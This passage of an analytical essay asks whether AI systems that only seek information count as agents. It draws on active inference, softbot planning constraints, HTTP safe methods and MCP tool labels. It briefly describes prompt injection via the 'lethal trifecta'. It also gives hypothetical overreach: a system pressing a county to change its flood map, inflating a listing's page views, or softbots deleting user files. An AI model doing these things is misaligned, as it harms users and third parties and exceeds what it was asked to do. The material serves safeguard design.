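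This handles mixed cases better than a test of purpose does, because nobody has to decide which function of an action is the main one. An email asking the county office a pointed question about its flood map might have high epistemic value, because the answer would reduce the system's uncertainty, and high pragmatic value, because the question could prompt the office to change the map in line with the system's preferences.

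It also explains why giving the system an official survey helps check its purpose. Once the survey has answered the question, asking the county has almost no epistemic value, so any further emails must be worthwhile for another reason. That reason could be a preference, but it could also be curiosity about a different question.

Epistemic and pragmatic value are hard to calculate for a language model with a search tool because nobody has written down its beliefs and preferences, as someone has for the agent in the maze. An observer could ask the model for probabilities before and after each step, much as Liu and colleagues would have systems record their evidence. If the model reports its probabilities accurately, this would give a rough estimate of epistemic value. The model's preferences, which a developer would most want to know, would be harder to recover.

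The epistemic and pragmatic values also depend on how someone describes the task. Suppose the flood-risk system's developers reward it whenever the buyer accepts an answer as final. The buyer's acceptance is then a preferred outcome, so part of the value of searching becomes pragmatic, although the searches look the same as before.

### Information valued for a later choice

Decision theory has an older measure of the value of information, which gives different answers. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) traces it to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard, who defined it as the reward a decision maker would give up to resolve an uncertainty, for instance by asking a clairvoyant. It equals the expected reward from choosing after learning the fact, minus the expected reward from choosing now.

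In the maze, an agent that knows where the food is can expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. At even odds, an agent that has to choose without the cue can expect 0, so the cue is worth 1.6. If left is already 90% likely, the agent can expect 1.28 without the cue, which is then worth 0.32. (The cue's epistemic value at 90% happens to be 0.325, but this is a coincidence. If wins and losses were worth ten times as much, the value of information would be 3.2 and the epistemic value would stay the same.)

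For a decision theorist, then, information is worth only what it adds to a later choice. Active inference also values information for its own sake. A small change to the maze shows the difference. Suppose the agent can watch another mouse try the left arm before making its own choice. If the agent starts at even odds, it will go left if the other mouse wins and right if it loses, which raises its expected utility from 0 to 1.28. If it is already 90% sure of the left arm, watching is worth nothing to its choice, because no result gives it a reason to change its plan. A win makes it surer of going left, and a loss brings it back to even odds, where left is as good as right. Watching still has an epistemic value of 0.146 nats.

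The gap can be much wider. Suppose a coin lies under a cup in the maze and has nothing to do with the food. Looking under the cup has no value for the decision, but if the coin is one of the hidden states in the agent's model, looking has an epistemic value of 0.693 nats, the same as the cue at even odds.

Yang and colleagues treat expected information as a stand-in for what exploring adds to later reward, which is usually too hard to compute. They point out that this measure covers only one action ahead and gives equal weight to information about every aspect of the world, although reward usually depends on only a few. One can partly fix the equal weighting by counting only information about the variables that matter for the task, which would exclude the coin, but somebody then has to decide in advance which variables matter.

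An agent that looks only one action ahead can also explore too little. When it is 90% sure the reward is in the left arm, it goes straight there under the one-step score. If it has time for both visits and looking at the cue carries no penalty, it should look at the cue first, because that plan has an expected value of 1.6, compared with 1.28 for going straight to the left arm.

### How far the two approaches agree

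Wei takes expected free energy as given and compares an agent that uses it with a perfect maximiser of expected reward. The perfect maximiser has no separate term for information, but it still seeks information because it foresees how an observation would change its later choices. In the maze, it sees that going to the cue would let it pick the correct arm.

For comparison, Wei describes a naive planner, which updates its beliefs but always plans as if it would learn nothing more. At even odds, this planner assigns "cue, then left" no more value than going left on a guess, so it has no reason to check the cue. The standard form of expected free energy plans in the same naive way and then adds a bonus for information. Wei argues that the bonus makes up for some of what the naive planner loses by ignoring future learning.

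In *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) ran three simulated mice through a similar maze for 50 trials each. The mouse that minimised expected free energy went to the cue and then to the cheese every time. The mouse that maximised expected utility was as likely to wait in the centre as to go to the cue. Sajid and colleagues conclude that maximising expected utility leads to worse behaviour. But their utility maximiser appears to be Wei's naive planner, and a decision maker that followed Howard would have gone to the cue. The simulation therefore shows that an information bonus helps an agent that doesn't plan for what it will learn, not that decision theory is at fault.

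Wei's main theorem sets an upper limit on how much reward each planner can lose relative to the perfect maximiser. The limit is lower for expected free energy than for naive planning, and the difference is proportional to the information available. However, a lower limit doesn't guarantee smaller losses, as Wei acknowledges in calling the limits conservative. The proof also assumes that every step yields at least 2 nats of information. The answer to a yes-or-no question yields at most 0.693 nats, so the theorem doesn't cover the maze or the question of whether a house is in a flood zone. The explanation of why the bonus helps is convincing without the theorem.

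The agreement also depends on the scale of the preferences. Multiplying them all by a constant affects choices in the same way as dividing the weight on information by that constant. If a win in the maze is worth only +0.2 and a loss −0.2, then at 90% going left scores 0.128 + 0.146 = 0.274, less than the 0.325 for the cue, so the agent checks the cue even though it is already fairly sure of the answer. Wei therefore requires preferences strong enough to outweigh the available information, and warns that weaker ones may distract the agent from its task.

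In "sophisticated inference", a newer version of the theory that Friston and others published in 2021, the agent plans for what it will learn. The pragmatic part of its score therefore already includes the value of information in Howard's sense, but the score still adds the epistemic bonus. Wei notes that this bonus now stops the agent from matching the perfect maximiser. The epistemic term thus substitutes for foresight when an agent plans poorly, but an agent that plans well does not need it to gain reward. If such an agent still has the term, it is seeking knowledge partly for its own sake.

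### Disputed foundations

Friston and colleagues argued that information-seeking follows from a deeper principle. In their view, an agent that perceives by minimising free energy should also expect to minimise it in future and choose its actions accordingly. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) dispute that this argument leads to the formula for expected free energy.

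Millidge and colleagues start from the free energy that an agent minimises when it perceives. One part of it rewards beliefs for explaining the observation, and another penalises them for moving away from what the agent believed before. When the same quantity is applied to future observations, the penalty falls on plans that are expected to change the agent's beliefs. An agent that minimised it would try to get what it wants while learning as little as possible. Millidge and colleagues call this quantity the free energy of the future, and show that subtracting the expected information gain from it gives expected free energy. On their account, the epistemic term is there "by construction".

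Whether the free energy of the future discourages learning depends on how one factors the preference distribution. With the factoring used in the derivation above, it reduces to minus the pragmatic value, so the agent is indifferent to information. The original argument required that the free energy of the future not reward information, and it doesn't in either case.

Millidge and colleagues offer a different foundation for the formula's epistemic term, though they don't object to using the formula. The same term appears, with a slightly different term for preferences, if an agent minimises the divergence between the future it predicts and the future it wants. Ortega and Braun (2015), in *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, had already suggested that such terms can also be read as the cost of processing information, so the name "epistemic value" is itself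 an interpretation.

A second criticism is that researchers write expected free energy in several ways. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, ask whether four common versions follow from a single definition. One is the sum of epistemic and pragmatic value. Another adds "risk", the divergence between the observations an agent forecasts and those it prefers, to "ambiguity", the unpredictability that would remain if it knew the hidden state. These two versions always give the same total but divide it differently. The risk and ambiguity version has no separate term for information gain. At even odds, it gives the cue and the arms equal risk, and the agent chooses the cue because its ambiguity is zero while an arm's is 0.325. How epistemic an action looks therefore depends partly on which version researchers use.

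In a revised version published in *Neural Computation*, Champion and colleagues find that no single definition meets all its users' needs. If risk is defined in terms of observations, all four versions can be recovered, but nobody has rigorously justified the definition. There is a justification for defining risk in terms of hidden states, but then the split into epistemic and pragmatic value no longer follows.

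Champion and colleagues also find that an agent can't combine arbitrary preferences about observations with preferences about states. In the maze above, for example, the preferences make a win about 55 times as probable as a loss, but even the correct arm produces only nine wins for every loss, so no mixture of hidden states could produce the preferred ratio. The scores in the table are still valid because they use preferences about observations alone, and Champion and colleagues accept that systems built this way work.

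Defenders have conceded part of this criticism. Champion and colleagues report that researchers now recognise that the free energy of perception and the expected free energy of planning are very different quantities. A 2023 paper by Friston, Da Costa and others offers a new foundation in statistical physics, under which the versions coincide for systems with almost no random fluctuation, where observations reveal the hidden state almost perfectly. The result therefore applies best where a system has least need to seek information. Champion and colleagues consider the general case, in which observations are unreliable, still open.

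The dispute has limited bearing on where to draw a boundary, because epistemic and pragmatic value are both well defined whatever their origin, and anyone who knows an agent's beliefs and preferences can compute them. It does call into question the idea that any properly constructed agent must seek information. If Millidge and colleagues are right, a designer decides whether to reward information, and by how much.

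### A system without preferences

A designer could also keep the reward for information and remove the agent's preferences over outcomes. Pragmatic value is then the same for every plan, so the agent chooses between plans by epistemic value alone. Sajid and colleagues show that in this case active inference becomes optimal Bayesian design, a statistical method for choosing the most informative experiment.

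Their third simulated mouse worked this way. It went to the cue, learned where the cheese was, and then stayed at the cue or returned to the centre, never ending a trial in either arm. Sajid and colleagues remark that it "gets bored". In the maze with the 90% payoffs, such an agent would choose the cue even when it was already 90% sure where the cheese was, because it would expect to gain 0.325 nats of information from the cue and only 0.146 from an arm.

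An agent with no preferences over outcomes still ranks its plans and acts on the ranking. It acts to reduce its own uncertainty, and the model it was given determines what it can be uncertain about. If the flood-risk system's model contains one unknown, whether the house is in the zone, the system has nothing left to do once it has the answer. If the model also contains next year's revision of the map and the views of the people revising it, the system has more to find out, and it may never finish because those things keep changing.

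A purely epistemic system scores a plan only by how informative it is. Opening a web page scores the same as filing a records request that occupies the county office for a week if the two are equally informative. If the request is slightly more informative, the system files it. To make the system choose the web page, its developers would have to make the office's lost week count against the request. That would give the system a preference over outcomes, so it would no longer be purely epistemic.

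## Finding out and making true in AI planning

A purely epistemic system files the records request because its score doesn't count the county office's lost week. A boundary based on effects would count that week, since it depends on what an action changes, whatever the action's purpose. AI researchers needed rules like this in the 1990s, when a group at the University of Washington built "softbots" (software robots), programs that planned and ran commands on Unix machines and the early internet.

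*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) gives the example of a request to send the budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University. The softbot first has to find out which Mitchell the user means, which documents to send, and what Mitchell's email address is. If a search looks like a lot of work, it asks the user for more detail, though Etzioni and Weld wanted it to weigh this against the annoyance its questions would cause. Much of a softbot's work was finding things out, and its designers had to make sure that it didn't answer a question about something by changing the thing itself.

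### Two kinds of effect

*Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes a softbot called Rodney, whose planner had descriptions of more than forty commands. Each description listed the command's effects and marked each one as `cause` or `observe`. A `cause` effect changes the world, as when `compress` shrinks a file. An `observe` effect changes only the planner's information, as when `wc` counts the words in a file. A single command can have both kinds of effect.

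Goals were also marked, so that Rodney could achieve a `satisfy` goal by any means, but for a `find-out` goal had to learn whether something was true without changing it. Etzioni and colleagues explain the need for `find-out` with the example of a user who wants to locate the file named core-dump. If this were a `satisfy` goal, Rodney could rename the user's paper "core-dump" and report success. If the user then told it to delete core-dump, Rodney would delete the paper.

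*Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) gives a more drastic example. A softbot can gain complete knowledge of a directory's contents either by listing them or by deleting every file. A goal of simply knowing the contents wouldn't rule out the deletion.

When someone wants a result and not an answer, it can be sensible to make something true instead of finding something out. This is a mistake only if the goal was to find out. Smith and Weld (1998), in *Conformant Graphplan*, point out that it may be hard to tell whether a work surface is clean but easy to clean it. The house buyer could likewise insure against floods without learning which zone the house is in.

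### Looking in the directory or moving the file

*Leap Before You Look* (Golden, 1998) describes a later planner, PUCCINI, with a more careful way of stating information goals. Suppose the softbot's goal is to compress aips.tex, and it plans to use a command that compresses everything in the directory /papers. This works only if aips.tex is in /papers. The softbot can list the directory to check whether the file is there, or it can move the file there. Either is acceptable, because the file's location matters only for compressing it.

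Suppose the user asks whether aips.tex is in /papers. If the softbot moves the file there, it will know where the file is, but the user will learn nothing about where it was. A `satisfy` goal doesn't prevent this, since it requires only that the softbot know the answer at the end.

PUCCINI could instead take an `initially` goal, which requires the softbot to know by the end of the plan whether something was true when it received the goal. The softbot has to look to find this out, because moving the file would change that fact and hide its starting value.

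The softbot may move the file once it has looked, because it then knows what was true at the start and the move doesn't change that. Golden needed this permission for ordinary requests, such as finding the file currently named paper.tex and renaming it kr.tex. A user could also combine `initially` with `satisfy` to let the softbot change something freely, as long as it restored the original value by the end.

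A `hands-off` goal is stricter and forbids the softbot from changing the fact, before or after learning it. A user could apply it to the existence of files to stop the softbot from deleting any.

Golden mainly addressed a different problem, which was that most planners had to know an action would work before taking it. PUCCINI could act on an assumption and check it afterwards. The check had to be an observation, because making the assumption true later wouldn't show that it had been true when the softbot acted, and the softbot couldn't change the fact in the meantime. Given ten typical requests, PUCCINI found plans for all ten with this method and for only two without it. Golden concedes that the comparison isn't entirely fair, since the command descriptions relied on the method. The same problem arises in the flood-risk example, where someone who emails a county office can't be sure that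 it knows the answer until it replies.

### What an information goal leaves open

If the buyer's question becomes an `initially` goal, the system has to learn whether the house was in the flood zone when the buyer asked. It can't do this by getting the county to redraw the map. If the system's email leads an employee to correct the map and then reply that the house is outside the zone, that reply is the wrong answer under the `initially` goal, because the house was inside the zone on the official map when the buyer asked. It may still be the answer the buyer wants, since the corrected map is presumably the one that matters for the purchase.

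An `initially` goal protects only the fact it is about. In one of Golden's examples, an agent finds out whether a safe's combination is 31-24-15 by dialling it. Dialling doesn't change the combination, so an `initially` goal about the combination would allow it, even though the safe may now be open. Golden adds that trying every combination would be a bad idea if the safe had an alarm, but a planner would need something other than the information goal to rule that out. Similarly, a records request doesn't change the flood zone, so `initially` allows the request no matter how long staff spend searching the archive.

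It also allows the system to change the map after it has the answer. A `hands-off` goal would prevent that, but the system could still press the county to drop a planned revision, because stopping other people from changing a fact doesn't change the fact.

### Constraints on everything else

A designer who cares about the open safe needs rules about facts the goal doesn't mention. Weld and Etzioni (1994) proposed two in *The First Law of Robotics*. Their example is a softbot that is told to bring disk use below 90% and deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up. The plan achieves the goal, and nothing in the goal forbids it.

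A `dont-disturb` constraint names a condition that the agent must never make false. Let $W_0$ be the world at the start, $W_j$ the world after the agent's $j$-th action, and $C\theta$ the condition $C$ applied to particular objects, such as one file. A plan of $n$ actions satisfies the constraint if, for every step $j$ from 1 to $n$ and every choice of objects,

$$W_0\models C\theta\;\Rightarrow\;W_j\models C\theta$$

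In words, whatever met the condition at the start must still meet it after each action. The agent doesn't have to repair existing violations. If the condition is that a colleague's files are private and one of them is already public, the agent can leave it public. Placing this constraint on both a condition and its opposite has the same effect as `hands-off`.

For the disk, the constraint is that each item is either on tape or still a file. When the planner evaluates deleting paper.tex, it compares each listed effect of the command with this constraint. After deletion, paper.tex is no longer a file, which breaks the constraint unless there is a copy on tape. The planner can therefore add a step that copies the file to tape first, or look for a plan that doesn't delete it. If every way of freeing space breaks the constraint, the planner refuses the user's request.

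A `restore` constraint is weaker. The agent may break the condition along the way but has to make it true again by the end, unless the user's goal $G$ requires otherwise:

$$W_0\models C\theta\;\Rightarrow\;\big(W_n\models C\theta\ \text{ or }\ G\models\neg C\theta\big)$$

In Weld and Etzioni's example, a softbot looking for an old message uncompresses some mail files, searches them, and compresses them again. They expected such tidying to be easy in most software because most commands have an inverse. `dont-disturb` takes priority over the user's goal, which takes priority over tidiness.

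Weld and Etzioni suggested a further constraint, `min-consume`, that would make an agent use as little as possible of any resource it has to use up. An employee's hours are such a resource, so `min-consume` could supply the preference that a purely epistemic system lacks. Weld and Etzioni had no efficient way to implement it, because finding the plan that uses the least may mean examining every plan.

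All of this depends on the list of effects. Weld and Etzioni assume that each action's description lists everything the action changes, that the results are fully predictable, that the agent knows the initial state completely, and that nobody else changes anything. These assumptions are reasonable for deleting a file on a machine nobody else is using. For an email to the county, the description might list only one effect, that the office receives a message. A constraint against occupying the staff would then do nothing unless the description also included the hour someone will spend on the reply, and no constraint would cover the corrected map.

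The assumption of complete knowledge is especially awkward here, because an information-seeking system exists to deal with incomplete knowledge. PUCCINI worked with what Golden calls "massively incomplete" information. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged this problem and ended by asking how to weaken the assumptions. Their article on the Internet Softbot, from the same year, describes the constraints as preliminary and not yet implemented.

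### Safe methods on the web

The web has a simpler rule, which doesn't require anyone to list effects. Browsers and other programs send HTTP requests, each of which has a method. GET retrieves a page, while POST usually submits data, such as a completed form. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, eds., 2022), distinguishes "safe" methods such as GET from the rest, a distinction that goes back to the 1990s.

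*HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, by the software firm thoughtbot, quotes the definition of a safe HTTP method from RFC 7231, which RFC 9110 has since replaced. A method is safe if its meaning is "essentially read-only", so that the client (the program making the request) does not request or expect any change on the server. Reasonable use of the method should also cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden on the server.

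Under the definition, GET still counts as safe even if the server does something potentially harmful when it receives the request, because the client didn't ask for the extra behaviour and so isn't accountable for it. The HTTP/1.0 version, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, makes the same point and adds that some sites consider such side effects a feature.

Engineers have long found this line hard to draw. In a 1995 message to the group working on HTTP, Shel Kaphan of Amazon defined a side effect as a change in the server's future behaviour that users could detect, which excludes entries in a log file. But he called the distinction "somewhat fuzzy", because someone could write a program that moved money according to the number of characters in a log. In 2017, Kyle Rose suggested to an HTTP mailing list that the standard defines safety from the client's side because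 the client presumably can't know what the server does.

The HTTP rule therefore classifies a request by its agreed meaning more than by its effects, and excuses the client from effects it didn't ask for. This is fair for a browser, which can't foresee those effects, but less convincing for an AI system that can. Suppose that, to complete step (e), the flood-risk system has to open a link in a confirmation email. Opening the link is a GET request, but the system opens it to activate the account, so it both expects and intends a change on the server.

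The HTTP method can also make a request that only looks something up seem like one that changes something. For example, a site may take searches through POST, which isn't a safe method. The IETF's draft *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) proposes a separate method for asking a server to run a query over its data.

### Labels on tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for AI applications to connect to tools. A server offers the tools, and the application that uses them is the client. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach four yes-or-no labels to each tool. The maintainers explain the labels in a blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

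| Label | Question it answers | If the server leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| read-only | Does the tool leave its environment unmodified? | assume no |
| destructive | If it modifies things, can it destroy as well as add? | assume yes |
| idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | assume no |
| open-world | Does it deal with outside entities? | assume yes |

The defaults are cautious. An MCP client should assume the worst about an unlabelled tool, whereas Weld and Etzioni's planner rules out any unlisted effect. In practice, many servers omit the labels, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

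Applications most often use the labels to decide when to ask a person. An application might run a read-only tool without asking, but show a list of files before running a tool that deletes them. The maintainers warn that this makes sense only if the client trusts the server, because a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. MCP's developer documentation, in *Class ToolAnnotations*, says that clients should never base decisions about using tools on labels from untrusted servers.

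When the labels were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client would use a label that it can't trust. The compromise was to call every label a "hint" and let each client decide how much weight to give it. A company that runs its own servers can reasonably base policies on the labels, but they are only information for someone who has installed a stranger's server. The maintainers advise anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach).

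An accurate label can still mislead, because a tool's risk depends on the other tools in the session. The maintainers cite what the developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an AI system can read private data, encounters text from strangers, and can send messages out. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or calendar entry, and the model may follow them and send the attacker the private data. A tool that searches someone's email changes nothing by itself, but it can supply the data for such an attack.

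As of July 2026, these four labels are still current. The Model Context Protocol's Tool Annotations Interest Group is assessing whether they are adequate and reviewing six proposals for changes. One idea is to label the result of a call as well as the tool, which would help with tools that do different things from call to call, such as an email tool.

### Searching a stored copy

A stricter option is to take the system off the live web and let it search a stored copy on its operator's machines. Nobody outside then learns what it is looking for, and opening a page can't trigger anything on a distant server. Kaphan similarly explains that a cache may answer a GET request from a saved page because the original server was only supposed to return the page.

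Someone still has to collect the copy, and every site will log their visit. But if they collect it before anyone asks about the house, those visits reveal nothing about the buyer and can't be an attempt to influence the county. This no longer holds if the system can order a fresh copy of a particular page, because the order causes a visit to that page.

The copy can become outdated as soon as it is made. If the county revised its flood map last week and the copy is a month old, the system will report the old zone without any sign of error. Golden and colleagues had the same problem with facts stored by their softbot, and gave those facts expiry times. A designer could do that here, with a short expiry for flood maps and a long one for the height of the land. Once a fact expired, the system would no longer treat it as known, but would have no way to check it.

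The copy is also incomplete. It probably leaves out pages that require an account, such as the engineer's report in step (e), and pages that a site generates only when a visitor types in an address, as many map services do. It can't contain what a county employee knows but never wrote down. These gaps make it harder to conclude anything from a failed search. Golden and colleagues let a softbot treat a missing fact as false only where it had established that its information was complete, for instance after listing a whole directory. Otherwise, the softbot treated the fact as unknown. By that rule, if the copy has no record of a flood on this street, the system can't conclude that there was none.

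### The flood-risk steps under each rule

The table shows how the rules classify steps that reach beyond the system's memory, assuming that the system has downloaded the data before it runs code and that a server labels its tools honestly.

| Step | Softbot marks | HTTP | MCP labels | Possible with a stored copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (b) search | `observe` | safe if it uses GET | read-only, open-world | yes, over old pages |
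| (c) open a page | `observe` | safe | read-only, open-world | if the copy includes it |
| (d) run code | `observe`, and `cause` for the new files | no request needed | not read-only, possibly destructive | yes |
| (e) register an account | `cause`, then `observe` | not safe | not read-only, additive, open-world | no |
| (f) email the office | `cause`, then `observe` if someone replies | usually outside HTTP | not read-only, additive, open-world | no |
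| (g) file a records request | `cause`, then `observe` | not safe if it uses a web form | not read-only, additive, open-world | no |

Both a rule about purpose and an `initially` goal permit all six steps. The other rules separate searching and reading from the last three steps, which change something for other people.

Running code gets the most alarming label despite its mild effects here, because the label covers everything the tool could do, including deleting files or, if it has network access, sending data anywhere. The softbot marks fit this step better because they describe one command with known effects, but somebody has to write them for each program the system runs. A sandbox solves most of the problem without labels or marks by limiting what the code can change or send.

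The effects rules also treat some very different actions alike. The labels don't distinguish emailing the office to ask about the flood zone from emailing it to request a change to the zone. A system could also load the house's listing a thousand times to make it look popular, using only GET requests and a read-only tool. The HTTP definition mentions "reasonable use", but no single request would look unreasonable.

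Even searching and opening a page count as pure observation only because the table leaves out small effects. A complete description of either would list the new entry in somebody's log as a `cause` effect. If the log entry counts, every step that contacts an outside server changes the world, and the boundary falls between the operator's machines and everything else. If it doesn't, someone has to decide which effects are too small to matter, and the answer may depend on who is affected. The search company won't notice one more query about an address, but the buyer might care a great deal if the seller could see it and hold out for a higher price.

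Restoring things afterwards helps with only some steps. The system can delete the files it made in step (d) and close the account it opened in step (e), although the site may keep a record of it. It can't give back the time the county's staff spent. For the last two steps, a designer would have to forbid the action in advance or limit how much staff time the system may use, and either rule requires an estimate of how people will respond.

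An effects rule makes these errors, but it is much easier to enforce than a rule about purpose. An operator can withhold the email tool and block every web request except GET without knowing the system's goals. The system could still search, read and run code in a sandbox, but like Karnofsky's tool, it would leave any further steps to the user.

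## Whether seeking information counts toward agency

Observing a system can't settle whether the steps it takes only to gain information make it an agent, because that depends on what the word "agent" should cover. But the choice of definition isn't arbitrary, because people usually call a system an agent to draw some conclusion about it, such as that it needs supervision or that it may reach its goal in ways nobody foresaw. A definition is useful if the conclusion holds for the systems it covers.

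### The argument against counting it

The argument for leaving information-seeking out has two premises.

1. The agency worth marking is the steering of the world toward preferred states.
2. An information-seeking act succeeds when the actor's beliefs improve, whatever state the world is in.
3. So information-seeking adds nothing to agency.

The flood-risk system succeeds equally whether it learns that the house is inside or outside the zone, whereas a system steering the world toward a particular outcome would do better in one case than in the other.

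Rashid gives a reason to accept the first premise. Rashid's threshold is the point where a system's output becomes an "executable intervention in the world", and *When the Machine Starts to Act* explains that the worry behind it is about responsibility. Between knowing something and acting on it, a person can hesitate or notice that a step is premature. That pause remains when a system only reports the flood zone, because the buyer still has to decide about the house, but it disappears if the system withdraws the buyer's offer itself.

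Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 AI products. To qualify, a product must be capable of "creating substantial changes" in its environment, which in practice means having write access to a computer. They contrast browser agents with chat products that have web search, which mostly retrieve and summarise information. Requiring effects makes sense for their purpose, which was to list systems with a large economic and scientific impact rather than to propose a definition.

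The boundary makes less sense for other purposes, such as predicting whether a system will find unforeseen routes to its goal. That depends partly on how well the system plans, and it may plan very well before it has changed anything. The word "world" in the first premise is also a problem, because a system that works toward knowing the answer is steering toward a preferred state inside itself. A defender can limit the premise to states outside the system, which seems fair, but that brings back the difficulty of saying where the system ends.

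The second premise is true of the fact the flood-risk system is trying to learn, but not of everything else. The system can't read the engineer's report until an account exists in the buyer's name, and it can't get an answer from the county until an employee writes one. It has to bring these states about, and it fails if it can't.

A defender could reply that these states are only means, which the system would drop if it got the answer some other way. That is true, but it is also true of most of what any agent does. Someone who wants to win an election doesn't care about leaflets for their own sake, but getting them printed and delivered is still steering. In Neth and Müller's terms, most information-seeking steps are practical actions that serve a theoretical one. If practical actions count when they serve a practical goal, the defender needs a reason not to count them when they serve a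 theoretical one.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion covers only systems whose sole goal is to gather information. A system with other goals makes better choices once it knows more. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook treats information gathering as part of rationality for this reason. In its example, someone who steps into a busy road without looking has acted irrationally, even if they get across. Similarly, looking up a dozen flights helps a booking system choose a good one.

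Only a narrower version of the original conclusion holds. A system that seeks only to learn a fact is not steering that fact, although it may steer many other things in the process.

### The argument for counting it

The opposing argument is about how a system chooses its steps.

1. Choosing queries well, and revising them when they fail, requires a model of what one's own actions will bring.
2. Choosing by such a model is what definitions of agency test.
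3. So information-seeking counts toward agency.

Suppose the flood-risk system searches for the street name and gets only property adverts. To do better, it has to predict that adding "elevation survey" would bring up different pages, and that those pages would contain more information about the height of the house. It may also have to compare another search with emailing the county, which takes longer but is more likely to provide the answer. The active inference agent makes the same kind of calculation when it chooses between the cue and an arm of the maze.

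Much information gathering involves no model of what a search will return. In basic retrieval, fixed code fetches the passages. Even a system that revises its queries may be following a habit. If it did thousands of searches in training, it may have learned to try fewer words after a failed search, without predicting what the shorter query will return.

The premise is therefore about seeking information well in conditions that the system's habits don't cover. If a system can read the description of an unfamiliar records database and work out a sensible first query, habit is a poor explanation for its success. The more varied the sources it handles, the more plausible it becomes that the system predicts what they will return.

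Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, used information gathering as a test of something close to this. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities toward a given goal, and call it a key agentic property. Their measure is

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

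where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average score on a task, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the score from acting at random, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. For example, if random choices score 15, the model could score 17.5, and it in fact scores 17, its goal-directedness is 0.8. Dividing by what the model could achieve separates a model that can't do something from one that doesn't bother.

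In the information-gathering task, a model had three to five blocks, whose heights it didn't know, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, one measurement is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and averaging sixteen reduces the error to about 0.2 cm. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate one block's height, which showed how well it could measure when it tried.

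Most models were not fully goal-directed, and they were particularly weak at gathering information, often taking too few measurements when measuring was one part of a larger task. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025, mostly on models from 2024, and couldn't evaluate reasoning models systematically, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The test's design is more relevant here, because it checks whether a system takes as many measurements as the task calls for. Doing so is evidence that the system is choosing its steps by what they will contribute to the goal, whereas measuring by itself shows very little.

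### What the definitions test

The second premise of the argument that information seeking counts toward agency depends on how "agent" is defined, and definitions vary a lot. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven. The broadest, from Russell and Norvig (1995), includes anything that can be viewed as "perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon that ...". An information-seeking system easily meets this definition, but so does a thermostat, and neither needs to plan to qualify.

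The same comparison includes a 1997 definition by Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, in which an agent pursues its own agenda and acts "so as to affect what it senses in the future". This definition fits information-seeking unusually well, because a search query affects what the agent senses next.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers the clearest test of planning. It defines agents as systems that "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different ...", where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A firm that sets prices to make a profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had changed. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

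Their worked example is a mouse on ice that can step left or right. It goes where it meant to with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Stepping right therefore wins the cheese with probability

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$$

and stepping left wins it with probability 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips the other way three times in four. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change should step left to end up on the right. If it does, it was choosing its steps by their results.

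A system that acts only to answer a question can be a full agent under this definition, because the test does not require a physical goal like the mouse's cheese. Suppose a fault in the county's mail system sends most emails for the planning office to the parks department, and vice versa. If the flood-risk system learns of this and starts writing to the parks address to reach the planners, it passes the test in the same way as the mouse.

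The test also shows what a system is trying to influence. Kenton and colleagues point out that only a system that adapts in this way can be said to be trying to influence something, rather than influencing it incidentally. Suppose the county announces that emails from the public can no longer affect the flood map, though its staff will still answer questions. A system that was emailing only to get an answer would continue. If the system stops, it was probably trying to affect the map.

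The test is difficult to apply to language models. Kenton and colleagues say that most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) fail it once training ends, because their policy is frozen and wouldn't adapt. Only the system together with its training process passes. A deployed language model usually has frozen weights too, but it receives a description of its tools each time it runs. If the search engine is now described as listing the oldest pages first, a capable model will add a recent year to its query.

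Whether this counts as a change of policy depends on what "policy" means. The policy has changed if the word means how the model handles this particular task, but not if it means the model's whole way of turning prompts into queries. The first reading seems better because a language model can adapt when told about a change in plain language, which is part of why Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents.

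*Position* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It treats reasoning and acting as distinct but alternative ways of reducing uncertainty, and defines an agent as something that coordinates internal and external tools to achieve a goal. External tools are those that "acquire new information or induce state changes". Because of the "or", a system whose only external tool is a search engine can be an agent. A model that only reasons can't be one, because it has no external tools to coordinate.

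Companies' definitions of AI agents also tend to include information-seeking. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and Anthropic's systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Neither definition explicitly requires a system to change anything. Finding out whether a house floods is a task, and a system that decides which office to ask is directing its own tool use.

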